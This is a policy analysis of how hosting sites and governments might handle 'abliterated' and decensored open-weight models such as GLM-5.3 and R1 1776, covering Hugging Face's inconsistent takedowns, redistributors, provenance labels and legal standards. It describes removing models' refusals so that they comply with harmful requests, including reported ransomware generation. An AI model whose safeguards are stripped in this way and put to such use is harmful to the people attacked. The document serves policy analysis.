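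Ball and Hackemann propose counting a restriction as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of everyone else. Under this test, removing information about a historical massacre would be misuse, while removing weapons instructions usually would not. Outsiders can apply the test only if they know what the maker removed, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details. Publishing the categories of removed material would expose a political filter but give little help to someone seeking weapons instructions, who already knows what to look for.

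## What hosting sites and governments can do after release

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, but most users of altered models still depend on a website to store the files, a redistributor to shrink them, or a company to rent out models too large for users to run themselves. Sites and governments can act at each of these points. Removing a file from one website mainly makes it harder to find. Acting against a company that sells access to an altered model achieves more, because the company can cut off its customers directly.

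### What Hugging Face forbids

*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. The uncensored models and copies that 10a Labs found would make up about 0.4% of those models, so moderators can't realistically find them by reading pages one at a time.

Hugging Face has had content rules for years and updated them in June 2023 (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). The current version dates from April 2025, according to the *Hugging Face Content Policy* page on ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. The policy lets the company remove content or close an account. Users can dispute a decision with the company or take it to a certified settlement body.

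The policy defines prohibited hacking content by its purpose. ConductAtlas quotes it as prohibiting "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". An abliterated model doesn't clearly fit that description, because the edit removes refusals in general and many of the model's users have no interest in hacking. A second clause covers content that attempts to generate malicious code. A broad reading of that clause would cover any model that is good at programming and rarely refuses, including the official GLM-5.3.

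The policy requires users to take steps before uploading to minimise the risk that anyone could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Someone who removes a model's refusals without adding other safeguards would find it hard to show that they had done this. The duty may not apply everywhere, since ConductAtlas also describes it as a duty for Australian users.

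A partner company also scans models uploaded to Hugging Face for malicious code that could damage a user's device, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. A model that would write ransomware on request can pass this scan because its file may contain only numbers and no malicious code.

### The October removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which refuses 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Users only had to accept some conditions to download the files. A different account offered a copy of GLM-5.3 "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. That copy seems at least as clear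 a breach of the policy as the one Hugging Face removed.

The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. It had not changed its rules by 21 October, according to ConductAtlas. It may have acted on a complaint about a single page. If it removed the model because of its title, uploaders could keep the same weights online under a blander, less honest title.

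Taking down the modified version probably made little difference to what hackers can do. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one of Anthropic's tests once its restrictions were gone. But the official version, which stayed online, had already attempted all 13 of Irregular's simulated attacks. A site that wanted to limit hacking ability would have to consider removing the original too. However, defenders also use such models, as Hugging Face itself did after its break-in in July 2026. Boudier (2026) explains in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that commercial services had failed because the work involves submitting large amounts of real attack data.

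Enforcement against sexual deepfakes has also been inconsistent, even though the policy on them is clearer. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, all of which broke the site's rules. The difficulty of defining an offensive hacking model therefore can't fully explain the inconsistency over GLM-5.3.

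### Producers or redistributors

Removed models often reappear elsewhere. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced re-uploaded copies to Hugging Face. If the 5,000 figure covers only those copies, about a tenth or less of the deleted models reappeared there. Others may have moved to sites that nobody checked, but the small share suggests that a large removal can make many models harder to find.

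On paper, acting against redistributors looks far more efficient than acting against producers, because so few accounts make most of the copies. By the figures in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the three largest made 4,205 of the 8,164 compressed copies. Deleting all of those would reduce the average from 2.4 copies per original to

(8,164 − 4,205) / 3,471 ≈ 1.1

The average of 1.1 includes popular models with many copies and others with none, and the study doesn't report how many originals have copies only from those three accounts. The effect might also be short-lived, because compressing a model is a routine conversion that takes much less skill than altering it, and more than 1,000 other accounts already do it. Nobody has measured whether those accounts replaced the copies lost when the second-largest redistributor disappeared from Hugging Face.

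Lawful users would lose much more if the site closed some accounts rather than others. Uncensored models make up about 80% of the largest account's output and 74% of the second's. The third belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. The study gives his uncensored share as 6%, but 364 uncensored models out of 26,000 is only 1.4%. Closing his account would remove at least 70 ordinary models for each uncensored one.

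Hugging Face could avoid most of that damage by removing individual copies and leaving the accounts open. Model pages often link to compressed versions of the model, as R1 1776's page does, so moderators who remove an original could use those links to find the copies. The large redistributors could also check a list of removed models before they accept a request for a new copy. Both measures would fail when an uploader hides where a model came from, and neither would affect files on other sites.

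Ollama, the program with a built-in model catalogue that helped to spread the Dolphin models, may be a more important supplier to application developers than Hugging Face. In the 10a Labs study, about three times as many applications mention Ollama in their documentation as mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Removing a few Dolphin models from Ollama's catalogue would inconvenience more developers than deleting hundreds of obscure originals. But three-quarters of the applications have no clearly malicious purpose, so many of the affected developers would be doing nothing wrong.

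### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale has not gone through. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that regulators still had to clear it.

Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to every model builder and not to favour its own chips. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also writes that it can help to improve safety and model evaluation, but he gives no policy on altered models. As a richer owner, Nvidia could pay for more moderators, but it would also have a conflict of interest. It describes itself as the largest contributor of open models to the site, so it would be ruling on altered copies of its own products. More use of open models also means more demand for chips, which gives Nvidia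 a commercial reason to remove as little as possible.

### Labels and records of origin

A site that decides not to remove a model can still require the uploader to describe it. A useful label would include the model it was made from, who modified it, what they changed, and test results for the uploaded copy. Many uploads give much less information than this, and about a fifth of the original modified models that 10a Labs found don't state a method. R1's MIT licence doesn't require modifiers to list their changes, but a hosting site could make that a condition of upload.

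Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, explain why the original model's test results are not enough to assess modified versions. The developer tests one set of weights. Other people then retrain those weights, merge them with other models, compress them or connect them to tools, and nobody has to test the result before people use it. Attribution also becomes less reliable each time someone uploads the model again. If each uploader has an 80% chance of keeping the attribution record intact, the chance that it survives three uploads is 0.8³, or about 51%.

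A hosting site can create part of the record automatically by calculating a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents. Changing a single weight will almost certainly change the hash, so a user can compare hashes to confirm that a download is the same file that the modifier tested. A compressed copy has its own hash and needs its own test.

Hashes don't help people who use a model through a company's service, because those users never see the file. Perplexity's customers, for example, got a compressed version of R1 1776 in which some refusals had returned. A rule requiring companies to test the version they serve, with its system prompt and filters, would have addressed that problem. Complying would take little extra work, because companies already have everything they need to run the test.

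Labels are most useful to people who want to avoid an altered model or know what they are getting. They won't stop a criminal, who may search for the word "abliterated" to find such a model. If a site uses labels mainly to decide what to delete, fewer uploaders will label their models honestly.

### Four places for a government rule

A rule on release applies to a few known companies, before any copies are in circulation. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Models for learning would stay fully open, and those for research and development might require registration. The most powerful models would be available only to vetted organisations, with no public download. A regulator would assign each model to the most restrictive tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record.

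Under the proposal, a model whose safeguards don't survive retraining would get the narrowest access in its tier, or move up a tier until its maker produced better evidence. Most capable open models would face that penalty, since modifiers have defeated nearly every defence researchers have tested. Jurisdiction is the larger difficulty. The United States could forbid American companies to host GLM-5.3, but it couldn't make Z.ai withdraw the model in China, and it couldn't delete the copies people already have.

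A rule against modifying models to remove refusals would be the hardest to enforce, because abliteration takes little computing power and is done on private machines. Regulators could easily identify only companies such as Microsoft, which made its model safer, and researchers who publish their methods. The rule would also have to specify which refusals a modifier must keep. If it protected all of them, it would make R1 1776 illegal, though that model was modified to remove Chinese government censorship.

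Rules on distribution apply to hosting sites, catalogues and redistributors. They can make altered models harder for casual users to find, but they also lead to mistaken removals. A government could require sites to remove specified material after notice and to explain each decision, which Hugging Face did not do in October.

Rules on use apply whether or not anyone modified the model. The best example is the EU's ban on nudification systems, in force since 2 December 2026. Before it took effect, the research group AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced a fake nude of a woman from a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). A ban on what a system produces applies to all seven, whereas a law against removing restrictions might have missed them because the request needed no jailbreak.

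The ban's effect will depend on who enforces it and against whom. The tools were applications running on Hugging Face, and an application is easier to treat as an AI system than a file of weights is. A person who runs the same model at home is much harder to find. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that after the test, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police portal for reporting illegal content.

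Rules on use work best against companies that sell access to the largest models, which few people can run themselves. A law could require a company like Abliteration, the startup that rents out an altered GLM-5.3, to keep records, respond to abuse and check who its customers are before helping them with hacking. The law would not cover people who can afford to run a downloadable copy themselves.

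### What governments are doing

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the president on communications policy, studied powerful open-weight models. According to Toh and Jain, it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor the models and to act as they became more capable.

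CAISI's tests now provide much of that monitoring, but the capacity to act is less developed. In August the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which major developers submit new models for safety checks before release. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026), the framework doesn't cover open-source models, and no federal policy requires developers to build in specific safeguards.

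If that report is right, the exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. The developer of a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model if a test goes badly months after release, but the developer of an open model has to act before publishing the weights. Including open models would not have bound Z.ai, because the framework is voluntary and aimed at major developers in general. It would have mattered more for American developers of open models, such as OpenAI and Nvidia. Despite the exclusion, CAISI and its British counterpart examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights.

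Stricter measures were under discussion at the same time. In early August, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the United States as considering a ban on open-weight AI. Two weeks later, Axios reported more cautiously that the administration appeared to be looking at ways to regulate open models. Neither report amounts to a published proposal. A ban on release in the United States alone would leave Chinese models as the main source of open weights.

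Elsewhere, most measures that affect open weights already exist, such as the EU's AI Act, the British AI Security Institute's tests and China's rules on public AI services. Chinese state media defend open release. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who argue that "blocking technology and building barriers" can't solve global AI risks. The newspaper had an obvious interest in promoting a Chinese model. The article is evidence of a diplomatic position, but weak evidence of what Beijing would do if a Chinese open model helped someone attack China.

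### One rule for two kinds of restriction

A law that treats the removal of political censorship differently from the removal of safety refusals could use one of three standards. A viewpoint standard is based on which opinions or version of events the altered model presents. A capability standard is based on what serious harm the model could help someone do. A conduct standard is based on what the modifier, seller or user did and knew. The table applies each standard to four altered models.

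| Model | Viewpoint | Capability | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Illegal or welcome, depending on the government | Same result as R1 | Legal |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Illegal or welcome, depending on the government | Same result as R1, despite its added refusals | Legal |
| Dolphin, Venice edition | Unclear, because it promotes no particular position | Probably legal, because the model is small | Legal unless Venice knowingly helps criminals |
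| Abliterated GLM-5.3 | Unclear, and irrelevant to the main danger | Restricted if the official GLM-5.3 is | Depends on marketing, customer checks and use |

Judging models by viewpoint fails as a standard because it lets every government protect its own account of events. The US could approve R1 1776 and China could ban it on the same principle. The standard is also useless for GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability is unrelated to viewpoint.

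The capability standard separates the cases without anyone having to decide why a refusal was there. Let *a*(*M*) be the best score on a set of dangerous tasks that testers can get from model *M* after they remove its refusals. The law restricts a model if *a*(*M*) exceeds a threshold *t*. If a modifier produces a new version *M*′ only by removing refusals, then

*a*(*M*′) ≈ *a*(*M*)

because the testers had already removed the refusals from *M*. R1 1776 therefore gets the same result as R1, an old model that many free ones now surpass. An abliterated GLM-5.3 gets the same result as the official one, which places responsibility on Z.ai's decision to release it. A modifier who trains a model to write better exploits raises *a*(*M*′) and becomes responsible for the increase.

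Under this approach, MAI-DS-R1 gets no credit for its extra refusals, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove those refusals. Customers of Microsoft's hosted version can't edit the weights, and Microsoft adds filters by default. It would be sensible to count refusals when judging a hosted service but not when judging a downloadable model.

A capability standard can still require political judgements, depending on which harms it lists. Most of the additional harmful requests that R1 1776 fulfilled in Microsoft's test were for misinformation. If the law counts misinformation as a dangerous capability, officials have to decide which political claims are false, and Chinese officials would include accounts of the Tiananmen massacre. Listing working malware and instructions for biological weapons carries less of this risk because people can recognise them without settling a political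 dispute.

The conduct standard would distinguish between two companies that sell the same abliterated GLM-5.3, one to security firms whose identity it has checked and the other to anyone who wants ransomware. Abliteration's version won't write child sexual abuse material or text about self-harm, 商傳媒 reports, so even a company that advertises unrestricted AI can keep some limits when it controls the service. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected in the same article that a US company was commercialising dangerous abilities with no oversight. A duty to check customers would answer much of that objection without making it a crime to remove a model's restrictions.

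### Three objections

Defenders of free expression have good reason to distrust rules about refusals. R1 1776 made suppressed history easier to discuss, and a ban on decensoring would have protected the Chinese government's restrictions even in the United States. Limiting the law to a short list of serious harms avoids that result, but a later government could lengthen the list. Private sites raise a similar concern. ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content* highlights a clause that lets Hugging Face moderate more types of content. Publishing the reason for each removal would help users see whether the site had begun removing political models as well as dangerous ones. Even Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about these models.

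A second objection is that removal is futile, since copies survive and anyone can make another. This is true of capable, determined attackers. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts the point but distinguishes criminals who strip out safeguards themselves from a site that offers the result to everyone. How much this distinction matters depends on the harm. Making a fake nude of a classmate is often impulsive, so a few obstacles may prevent it, but they will hardly slow a ransomware group with paid programmers. Futility is therefore a strong objection to removing one GLM-5.3 derivative, but a weak one to the EU's ban on nudification services.

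The third objection, that restrictions concentrate power, applies mainly to rules on release. Huang argues that open weights spread AI leadership across companies, institutions and communities. He has a commercial interest because he sells the chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI have one too when they warn about open models. People with less at stake also support the argument. Toh and Jain want to keep the most powerful weights private, but they still list private use, work in neglected languages and independent auditing among the benefits of openness.

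They reply that their restrictions would apply only to the most capable models, and that auditors would get supervised access to those. Supervised access would suit a team looking for security flaws better than it would suit researchers who study censorship. By examining models that anyone could download, outsiders established which of R1's political restrictions are in its weights, and which facts the updated R1 has learned but leaves out of its answers. Under licensed access, a researcher who wanted to test a model for propaganda from its home government might first need that government's permission.
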